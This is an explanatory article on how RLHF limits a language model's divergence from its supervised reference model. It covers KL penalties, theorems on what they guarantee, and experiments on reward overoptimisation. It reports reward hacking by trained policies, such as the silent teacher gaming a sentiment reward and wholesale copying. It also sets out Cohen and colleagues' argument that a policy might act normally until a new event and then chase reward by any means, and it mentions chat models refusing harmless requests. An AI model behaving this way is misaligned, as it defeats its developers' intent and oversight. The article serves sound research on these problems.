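# Policy divergence from the supervised model in RLHF: detection and control

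## What policy divergence is and how it shows

Policy divergence is the difference that develops during training between a language model and the model it started from. The term is used mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that OpenAI and other developers used to turn raw text predictors into assistants that follow instructions. In RLHF, a model writes replies, a second network scores them by imitating human judges, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring replies more probable. The model has to change to improve, but if it changes too much it may produce garbled text, pad its answers, or lose skills it had before. The usual measure of the change is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which most RLHF recipes also use to limit it.

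### The three training stages

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by sampling one token after another. It therefore assigns a probability, written π(y|x), to every complete reply y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and in RLHF the policy is the language model being trained.

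In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3 in the three classical stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they trained GPT-3 to imitate replies that hired labellers had written to about 13,000 prompts. In the second, labellers ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model that gives any reply a single score, higher for replies that people preferred. In the third, reinforcement learning, the policy started as a copy of the SFT model and wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each reply, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The team measured divergence from a frozen copy of the SFT model, called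 the reference model.

Reinforcement learning, the last stage, moves the model in ways that nobody has specified. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a fixed set of texts that people wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it to raise a numerical score. Any reply with a higher score counts as an improvement, even one unlike anything in the reward model's training data. When the policy produces a reply that scores above its own average, the algorithm makes that reply more likely, whatever the reason for the score.

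The reward model's score is only a proxy for the true reward, the quality it is meant to measure. In a cross-validation test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had been trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a good part of the error reflects disagreement among them. But the reward model can still overrate many replies, and a strong optimiser will tend to find them.

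### Counting the distance in nats

KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same set of texts. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over every possible text y. In words: draw texts from P, take for each one the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under P than under Q, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. One nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability, and ten nats to a factor of about 22,000. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

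Suppose that a prompt allows only two replies, A and B. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and after some training the policy gives them 0.5 and 0.5. The average over the policy's own samples, known as reverse KL, is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

The average over the reference model's samples, forward KL, is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

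The two directions give different values even in this tiny case, which is one reason KL is not strictly a distance, though practitioners often call it one. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains what each direction penalises. Reverse KL grows large when the policy puts substantial probability on text that is unlikely under the reference model, while forward KL grows large when the policy puts very little probability on text that is likely under the reference model.

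In the extreme case where the policy drops B altogether and always writes A, reverse KL is only 0.11 nats, while forward KL is infinite. If the policy instead spends half its time writing a third reply to which the reference model assigns a probability of one in a million, reverse KL rises to more than six nats. The standard RLHF penalty uses reverse KL, so it detects strange new text well but is rather poor at detecting the loss of replies that the reference model gave occasionally.

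There are too many possible replies to sum over, so training software estimates reverse KL from samples. The policy writes a reply, both models score it, and the software subtracts the supervised model's log probability from the policy's. The result for a single sample can be negative. In the example, reply A gives −0.59 and reply B gives +1.61, and the divergence is their average, 0.51. Several estimators exist, and they differ in noise and bias.

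Divergence also accumulates with length, because the log probability of a reply is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model to write 24-token continuations of passages from books in a happy or a vividly descriptive style, and steered it to a total divergence of 10 nats for the first style and 6 for the second. Ten nats over 24 tokens is 0.42 nats per token, so the policy typically gave each token it wrote about one and a half times the reference model's probability. Over a reply of 1,000 tokens, ten nats is 0.01 per token, a difference of one per cent. A KL figure without a length is therefore close to useless for comparing two systems. Even the per-token average can be the same for a slight change everywhere and a complete rewriting of the opening sentence.

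The choice of reference model matters just as much. For the book passages, Ziegler and colleagues measured divergence from a language model they had tuned on books but never trained on demonstrations of the task. Ouyang and colleagues measured it from the SFT model. Lambert notes that other teams use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

### The penalised reward

To keep the policy near the reference model, most RLHF systems change what they maximise. In place of the reward model's score r(x,y), the algorithm receives

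R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where π_ref is the reference model and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's samples, the second term is β times the reverse KL divergence.

The two-reply example shows how the reward and the penalty balance. Take β = 0.1 and a policy that has reached fifty-fifty. Reply B then incurs a penalty of 0.16, and reply A receives a bonus of 0.06. If the reward model scores B 0.22 higher than A, the two replies are equal once the penalty and bonus are included, and the policy stays at fifty-fifty. If β is halved to 0.05 and the scores stay the same, the policy settles at writing B nine times in ten. A general formula gives the point where the policy settles for any reward and any β. A large enough score can outweigh the penalty on any reply.

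The idea is older than RLHF for large language models. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) started with a small network that had learned to write melodies from 30,000 songs but repeated notes too often. The researchers wrote a reward based on rules from music theory, trained a copy of the network on it, and penalised the copy's KL divergence from the frozen original. They observed that earlier work had used supervised training only to start reinforcement learning, which then overwrote what the model had learned. In their own comparison, the original network gave the notes in melodies trained without the penalty an average probability equivalent to about 0.026, or one in 38. There were 38 options at each step, so measured against the original network, the melodies were essentially random. The penalised versions stayed closer to the original, and listeners preferred their melodies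 to the original's. However, the listening test does not appear to have included the unpenalised version, so the evidence for the penalty itself comes only from the probabilities.

Jaques and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty, which later papers repeat with small changes. The penalty preserves what the model learned from data, keeps the samples varied, and guards against incomplete or wrong rewards. They encountered a flawed reward when they applied the method to strings that encode drug-like molecules. The model could exploit the reward by writing one long chain of carbon atoms, "CCCCC…", which scored unrealistically well on one of the chemical measures, so they patched the reward by hand.

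Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to training on human preferences and gave three purposes for it. It acts as an entropy bonus, rewarding the policy for spreading probability over many replies. It keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because the raters judged only style and the penalty had to keep replies coherent and relevant. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the SFT model as the reference and kept the first two purposes. By 2022, Ouyang and colleagues gave only one purpose, to mitigate overoptimisation of the reward model, meaning training past the point where a rising score still brings better replies.

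These reasons are easier to assess if the penalty is split into two terms. The term −β log π(y|x) is the entropy bonus, which favours replies that are improbable under the policy. The term +β log π_ref(y|x) favours text that is probable under the reference model. The argument about reliability is less direct. Reward models are trained on comparisons between replies, many of which come from the reference model or related models, so a policy that stays near the reference will mostly produce the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Closeness to the reference model is therefore an imperfect proxy for closeness to the reward model's training data.

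### Three distances that share a name

Researchers use "KL" for at least three different quantities in the same training run. The penalised reward controls one of them, the policy's distance from the reference model. The reference model stays fixed, so this distance reflects all the changes to the policy since the run began.

PPO limits a different distance, the one between the current policy and the policy one update earlier. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a rule called clipping. For each action (in a language model, each token), the algorithm computes the ratio between its probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that collected the data. It then removes any incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping is meant to prevent destructively large single steps. On a set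 of simulated robotics tasks, runs with neither clipping nor a penalty finished with a lower average score than a random policy.

After each round, though, the new policy becomes the old one and the band moves with it, so clipping doesn't limit how far the policy can move in total. A token that gains 20% per round goes from a probability of 0.001 to about 0.85 in 37 rounds without ever leaving the band. Confusingly, Schulman and colleagues also tested a KL penalty with a coefficient called β, but that penalty measures distance from the previous policy. According to the publisher Manning's outline of a textbook chapter on these algorithms, typical language-model training takes one gradient step per batch, and clipping then often has little effect, while the KL penalty provides most of the restraint.

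The policy can also diverge from the sampler, the copy of the policy that generates the training text, often in separate inference software. The two are meant to be the same model, but the sampler may be running on weights that are a few updates old, and two programs can compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights. The algorithm then learns from text whose recorded probabilities differ slightly from those the current policy would assign. This can harm a run even when its divergence from the reference model is normal. In *Lecture 10* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert says that this drift has become more pressing than divergence from the reference model for models that act as agents over twenty or more turns. In one recipe for terminal agents that Lambert helped to develop, instability was absent below five turns and increased beyond ten.

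### Symptoms

When a policy has moved too far from its reference model, the trouble can show in several ways, singly or together.

- The text degenerates. Lambert lists repetition, sudden switches of language, a glut of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a badly wrong answer.
- Answers grow longer and fill up with stock phrases. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, of the same course, gives "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model" as signatures of early chat models, along with hedging and excessive apology.
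- The reward goes on rising while quality falls, to the point where, in the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences.
- Benchmark scores drop on tasks that the reward never covered. Ouyang and colleagues saw losses in reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and French-to-English translation, and called such losses an "alignment tax".
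- Replies to the same prompt become more alike.

The cause of the growth in length is fairly well understood. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When the edits also made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the paper's larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained against such a model is rewarded for extra length. The samples they printed from an over-optimised policy were long, poor and full of oddities, yet still conveyed the rough gist of the original posts. Over-optimised text therefore need not be gibberish, and a reader who glances at a few samples may miss the problem.

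Rising reward with falling quality differs from ordinary overfitting. Lambert explains that an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns higher reward on fresh prompts too, but the reward no longer tracks quality. Testing on held-out prompts will therefore not reveal the problem if the same reward model does the grading.

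None of these symptoms proves that divergence is the cause. In 2023 users blamed "too much RLHF" for chat models that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Lambert attributes those refusals largely to the developers' cautious guidelines for training data. A policy can learn excessive caution from such guidelines without diverging far from the supervised model.

### When divergence is excessive

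A divergence of zero means that training left the policy unchanged, so any improvement requires some divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that letting the policy move further raised the reward but made the samples less natural, and there is no obvious point at which the loss outweighs the gain. Practitioners do monitor the divergence, and Lambert says that a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model. But Lambert also shows a run with no KL penalty, in which the divergence rose and then fluctuated over about a million attempts while the reward climbed, and calls the shape of these curves healthy. That run used a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check of the answer. With a learned reward model, the same curves would be much less reassuring, because the reward also climbs during overoptimisation.

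A KL penalty does not guarantee good behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues kept the penalty on throughout their summarisation experiments, but their policy still copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries by wide margins. Copying made the summaries accurate, the instructions did not tell labellers to mark it down, and labellers could check for it quickly. The reward model had learned the labellers' habits well enough, and a smaller divergence would have reduced copying only to the extent that it reduced learning of any kind.

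## What mathematics says a limit on divergence can guarantee

A KL penalty trades reward against divergence. For any reward r, reference model π_ref and coefficient β, exactly one policy maximises the penalised reward, and a few lines of algebra give its formula. The same algebra shows how much a policy can still do within a given KL budget, which is a great deal at the budgets RLHF runs have used.

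### The policy that the penalty aims for

Take the reference model, multiply the probability of every reply by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

To check that this is the best policy, take logarithms, which gives log π* = log π_ref + r/β − log Z. Then substitute that into the reverse KL divergence between any policy π and π*:

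KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π_ref) − E[r]/β + log Z,

where E[r] is the average reward of replies drawn from π. Multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The left side is the penalised reward. On the right, β log Z does not depend on π, so maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising reverse KL to π*, and the maximum is at π = π*. Lambert gives the same derivation, calls π* the "reward-tilted reference", and notes that the equivalence holds only with the penalty, so a run with β = 0 has no such target.

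In the two-reply example, where the reference model writes B one time in ten, suppose the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies B's weight by e², about 7.4, which gives B a probability of 0.45 at a divergence of 0.41 nats. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, which gives B a probability of 0.9996 at a divergence of about 2.3 nats. That is close to the maximum for this example, ln 10 = 2.303 nats, which a policy reaches by always writing B. Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β copied from another team is therefore of little use unless the reward scale matches too.

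Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, even if the reward measures human preferences perfectly. On their reading, a run can fail in two ways. The target π* may be bad because the reward is wrong, or training may not reach the target. The divergence from the reference model does not distinguish between these failures.

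A developer can also cap the divergence instead of penalising it. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, point out that the two forms are equivalent, because varying β over its range gives the best policy for every cap. They also prove that, at the optimum, the gain in average reward over the reference model is exactly β times the sum of the reverse and forward KL divergences. In the example with β = 0.5, the two divergences are 0.41 and 0.29, so the gain is half their sum, 0.35, which matches the rise in B's probability from 0.10 to 0.45.

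Earlier work proved only an upper limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, showed that the gain grows no faster than the square root of the KL divergence if the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under the reference model (very high scores are about as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer).

Real training does not reach the optimum. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the best achievable trade-off between reward and divergence on a safety task and a summarisation task, PPO and two other common training algorithms achieved substantially less reward than was possible at the same divergence. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to the limit. Part of the divergence in an ordinary run therefore comes from changes that do not increase reward.

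### What ten nats can buy

Suppose the reference model shows some behaviour in a fraction p of its replies to a prompt. Sampling from the reference model and discarding every reply without the behaviour gives a policy that always shows it. Each remaining reply is 1/p times as probable as before, so the log ratio is ln(1/p) for all of them, and the KL divergence from the reference model is therefore also ln(1/p). No policy that always shows the behaviour has a smaller KL divergence from the reference model.

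Getting the model to show a behaviour in every reply therefore takes 2.3 nats if the reference model shows it in one reply in ten, and 6.9 nats if it shows it in one in a thousand. Ziegler and colleagues steered one of their style models to a divergence of 10 nats, which is enough for a behaviour that appears in about one in 22,000 replies. Few developers read 22,000 replies to one prompt, so they may never have seen a behaviour that their limit allows in every reply.

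Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the change in any event's probability to √(KL/2). When the KL divergence is 0.02 nats, no probability can change by more than 0.1. At 2 nats and above, the bound is at least 1, so it doesn't rule out any change.

Rare events have a sharper limit. Raising an event's probability from p to q costs at least q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln[(1−q)/(1−p)] nats. Solving for q at a budget of ten nats gives these ceilings:

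| Probability under the reference model | Highest probability the policy can reach with 10 nats |
|---|---|
| 1 in 22,000 | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 76% |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 23% |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 4% |

All of this applies to a single prompt, but training software usually reports divergence averaged over many. A policy that diverges from the reference by ten nats on one prompt in a hundred and matches it on the rest has an average divergence of only 0.1 nats.

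### Fluency and aims

A common argument is that the KL penalty keeps a model's sentences natural but does little to restrict what the model uses them for. A policy could write long, well-formed paragraphs that lead up to a bad action, and the penalty would barely increase. The ln(1/p) rule gives a way to test this argument.

Gibberish is extremely improbable under a language model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for nonsense strings that a reward model would score highly, and the best one had a log probability of about −1,340 under the chat model Llama 2. A policy that always wrote this string would diverge from Llama 2 by about 1,340 nats, so a limit of ten nats would allow it in less than one reply in a hundred. A fluent reply that flatters the user or includes a false claim can require far less divergence. If the reference model writes such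 a reply once in a thousand attempts, a policy can write it every time with a divergence of about seven nats. Most of that divergence comes from the few tokens where the reply starts to flatter or mislead, because the reference model would itself continue in the same way after them.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues saw this pattern in an experiment reported in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). They trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral as both the student and the reference model. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's answers, scored by a small classifier. They built a hard KL budget into the network instead of using a penalty, because in their attempts a fixed penalty either stopped the policy from learning at all or was outweighed once the policy found a high-scoring strategy.

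With a divergence limit of 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens, the policy learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student was too, and an empty answer from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The policy used most of the 20 nats in the first few turns. After that, the reference model also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy did so less reliably. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained reference model's conversations to those of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time and to those of the 10-nat policy 85% of the time.

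The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the team discarded as poorly optimised. Lengthening the conversation with the same total KL budget lowered the divergence per token, but empty replies stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that practitioners should think in terms of total divergence.

They also doubt that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from human behaviour than from the model that imitates it. This is possible because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose a person never does X, but an imitator gives X a tiny probability. A policy identical to the imitator then has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the person.

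Their main theorem extends the worry to more capable systems. The reference is an ideal Bayesian predictor fitted to a trusted person's actions. It considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One such explanation is that the person behaves normally until some new event E happens and afterwards pursues the reward by any means. Before E, this explanation fits the data exactly as well as the ordinary one, so its weight is lower only because its program is longer. A policy that follows it after E therefore has a small divergence from the reference, bounded by roughly the amount of code needed to specify the reward, the event and one further number. More training data raises this bound only by making the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred more complex, which happens extraordinarily slowly.

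No real language model is such a predictor. The experiment also did not test the part of the argument that links high reward to short programs, since optimality was not what made the teacher's silence simple.

The argument about fluency is right about the size of the penalties but too strong as a general rule. The KL penalty applies to text that is improbable under the reference model, whether the improbability comes from its grammar or its goals. A harmful plan that requires a long series of choices, each improbable even given the ones before it, incurs about as large a penalty as gibberish. A policy with finite KL divergence from the reference model also never does anything that the reference model never does. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, lacks this property. Under such a limit, the only actions that gain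 probability are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the reference model is a perfect copy of a trusted person. A KL limit is weakest against bad behaviour that is fluent, simple and already present in the reference model at a low rate. For example, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally trained a model on a reward with the wrong sign, and it produced obscene text in good English.

### When the errors in the reward have heavy tails

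If the reward model overrates a reply by e, the formula for π* multiplies that reply's weight by an extra exp(e/β). At β = 0.1, an error of 1 multiplies the weight by about 22,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the gap between training on the true reward and training on a proxy grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β. Averaging several reward models closes the gap if their errors are unbiased and independent, but it does not remove errors that the models share.

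Kwa and colleagues found that whether the penalty can contain such errors depends on how common extreme errors are. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A quantity's distribution is heavy-tailed if T(x), the probability that the quantity exceeds x, shrinks more slowly than every exponential. Formally, this means that e^(sx)·T(x) goes to infinity for every s > 0. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

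If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can reach any average reward at a divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof builds the policy directly:

1. Pick a constant c and a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of replies that score above t to c/t, and scale down all the others evenly.
2. Each favoured reply scores more than t, so together they add at least about (c/t)·t = c to the average reward.
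3. The divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/T(t)).
4. With a heavy tail, ln(1/T(t)) eventually falls below a·t for any positive a, however small. The divergence is then below a·c, and it goes to zero as t grows, while c can be as large as one wants.

Suppose c = 10 and the tail follows a power law, T(t) = 1/t³. At a threshold of t = 10,000, the policy writes a reply with reward of at least t once in a thousand times. This raises average reward by at least ten units, with a divergence of 0.02 nats. At a threshold of one million, the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With the exponential tail T(t) = e^(−t), the same gain requires about ten nats at either threshold, and with a normal distribution it already requires around 50,000 nats at the first threshold.

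This does not raise the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V is light-tailed, its average under the policy approaches its average under the reference model as the divergence goes to zero. The policy is then nearly identical to the reference except for very rare replies with absurdly high scores. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In the earlier formula, a heavy tail makes Z infinite for every β, so the target π* does not exist.

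This theorem concerns which policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues say that divergence and reward would more likely rise together in a real run. They also note that bounding the reward removes the problem but introduces a new error where the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading.

Their contrasting theorem is much more encouraging. If the true reward V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as β goes to zero. This is because exp((V+X)/β) splits into a factor for V and a factor for X, so when the two are independent, the policy tilts towards high V just as it would without the error.

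This result depends almost entirely on the error being independent of true quality. The paper includes a counterexample for a simpler kind of optimisation that keeps only replies with a proxy score above a threshold. True quality is normally distributed, and the error averages zero at every level of quality, but the proxy is noisy for middling replies and exact for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then come from middling replies that the proxy happened to overrate. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting true reward as zero, while direct calculation gives one standard deviation above the mean. Either way, true reward stops growing however high the threshold goes.

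To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts generated by Llama with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's text, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for adversarial strings, the best of which scored about 2.6 above Llama's average. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 in reward, at a divergence of 13.35 nats. If scores were normally distributed, a policy could gain far more at the same divergence, about five standard deviations, by favouring better replies.

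The evidence favours light tails but has gaps, because the tests measured the tails of the reward rather than of its error, and no search can cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, harder optimisation should keep improving the true reward. Yet in experiments where the true reward is known, it rises and then falls. Kwa and colleagues infer that the error and the true reward are probably not independent, and that features the reward model scores too highly also tend to make replies worse. If they are right, ordinary overoptimisation can occur even when the tails are light.

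### Penalties that grow faster than KL

KL is cheap because it charges for the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence charges for the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − 1.

Raising a behaviour's probability from p to 1 requires a divergence of 1/p − 1 under this measure. For the behaviour that appears once in 22,000 replies, that is about 22,000, compared with ten under KL.

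There is a better reason for the choice than mere severity. A reward model is accurate on average over the replies in its training data, and the question is how that accuracy carries over to a policy that writes different ones. Let e be the reward model's error. Its average size under the policy equals the average of (π/π_ref)·|e| under the reference model, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

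E_π|e| ≤ √(1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)) · √(E_ref[e²]).

The chi-squared divergence is therefore the factor by which errors can grow when the policy moves. KL divergence offers no comparable bound.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, built a training method on this inequality. Their method changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, so that the ratio appears alongside its logarithm. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can raise a reply's probability by a factor of up to about exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared term to the penalty lowers that limit to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit falls from about 22,000 to about 11.

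They illustrate the difference with an example where the data cannot settle the reward. The reference model gives a safe reply with probability 1/2 and two rare replies with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons. A dull reply takes up the rest. The safe reply has a reward of 0.5, one rare reply has a reward of 1, and the other has a reward of 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare reply appears in the data, and the learner may then guess wrongly which is better. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, a KL-penalised policy that has guessed wrongly gives the rare reply with reward 0 about 96% of the time. Under the mixed penalty, the figure is about 0.5%, and the policy almost always gives the safe reply. A larger β would prevent the KL-penalised policy from making this mistake, but it would also keep the policy from learning much when the reward is right.

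Huang and colleagues prove that their method performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that people choose between replies according to a standard statistical model (Bradley–Terry), that the compared replies come from the reference model, that the network can represent the optimal policy, and that the rewards implied by the policy stay bounded. The constant multiplying 1/√n grows exponentially with the reward range, so the theorem is better evidence about the form of the penalty than about how many comparisons a developer needs.

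Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reached the same divergence from another direction. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and they speak of reward hacking when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

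true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)].

The theorem applies only if the policy does nothing that the base policy never does. With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 9, the proxy has to improve by more than 1.8 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. A ten-nat behaviour can involve a χ² of 22,000, which raises that threshold to about 89 standard deviations.

The chi-squared divergence in this theorem compares occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. RLHF penalties compare only the choices the policies make in a given situation. The two comparisons coincide for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but they can differ over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its choices but drove the patient's glucose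 far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on choices alone can guarantee a true improvement.

In the diabetes simulation, the KL penalty on choices left the true reward at −73.4 (in thousands), no better than the base policy's −72.6, while the chi-squared penalty on occupancy raised it to −47.6. The difference was much smaller in the RLHF test, where chi-squared reached 16.94 and KL 16.81, from a base of 16.37. The KL runs varied by about 0.27, so this is weak evidence for switching. The case for occupancy penalties is stronger for agents that act over many turns, though the method needs an extra network to estimate the divergence. Applying KL to occupancy does not fix its weakness, since Kwa and colleagues observe that their heavy-tail result also holds in that case.

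### Bounds for KL as software computes it

These theorems assume an exact divergence, while training software estimates it from samples and sometimes clips extreme values. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the error that results when each log ratio is cut off at ±τ. (This clipping is separate from the clipping of update ratios in PPO.) They compare the penalised reward measured on n prompts, with K replies each, with the value it would have under the true reward and the exact KL. With high probability the gap is at most the sum of three terms:

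- a sampling error, proportional to 1 + 2βτ, which shrinks as 1/√n;
- a reward error, equal to √(1 + χ²) times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training distribution;
- a clipping error, equal to β times the average amount that the clipping removes.

The bound requires rewards between 0 and 1, a finite chi-squared divergence between the policy's text and the reward model's training data, a bounded reward-model error on those data, and log ratios with a finite average size. In this version, the policy must also be fixed before the evaluation. Choosing the best of M saved checkpoints on the same prompts adds a term that grows with log M.

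A low clipping threshold τ reduces the estimate's sampling error but changes the objective, and more evaluation data reduces only the sampling error. Tang and colleagues therefore derive a value of τ that balances the two. At 95% confidence with four replies per prompt, this value clips about the largest 4% of log ratios for 10,000 prompts and about 14% for 1,000 prompts.

The reward term matters most for divergence, and it grows fast. Since 1 + χ² is never smaller than e^KL, the multiplier on the reward model's error is at least e^(KL/2). If the reward model is off by 0.1 on its training distribution and the policy is 4.6 nats from that distribution, the term reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, and the bound guarantees nothing. At ten nats the multiplier is at least 148. Collecting fresh comparisons on the current policy's replies lowers the multiplier by moving the reward model's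 training distribution towards the policy.

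## Experiments with a known true reward

The theorems describe the best policy for a given reward and the errors that can occur despite a limit on divergence, but not where the true reward peaks in an actual training run. Finding the peak requires accurate measurements of quality at many points in the run, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a second reward model in place of human labelers, so that they could compute the "true" reward of any reply.

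### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues called it the gold reward model and treated its score as the truth. The experiment had four steps:

1. A GPT-3 policy, already fine-tuned on demonstrations, wrote pairs of replies to InstructGPT prompts.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as the better one.
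3. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation.
4. They optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling (draw n replies, keep the one with the highest proxy score), and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score along the way.

The scores were shifted so that the starting policy averaged zero, and the gold scores were scaled to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting average. PPO ran without a KL penalty except in the runs that tested the penalty.

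The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this pattern with human raters, but Gao and colleagues had enough measurements to fit curves to it.

### Two curves and their peaks

The curves are simplest in terms of d = √KL, the square root of the divergence from the starting policy. With R for the gold reward, the fitted laws are

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

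reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d).

The coefficient a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how fast overoptimisation cancels the gain. (The original paper writes them α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient.)

Each peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·ln d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a height of b·exp(a/b − 1). One worked case of each:

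| | Best-of-n, a = 1, b = 0.25 | Reinforcement learning, a = 1, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2 | 4.5 |
| KL at the peak | 4 nats | 20 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 16 nats | 148 nats |

Under the reinforcement learning law, the position of the peak depends exponentially on a/b. If b is 0.5 instead of 0.4, the peak moves from 20 nats to 7. A developer who estimates b from the early part of a run can therefore misjudge the peak's position badly. A moderate miss loses little gold reward, though, because the curve is flat near the top. In the worked case, a run that stops at half the ideal divergence gets 95% of the best gold reward, and one that stops at twice the ideal gets 92%.

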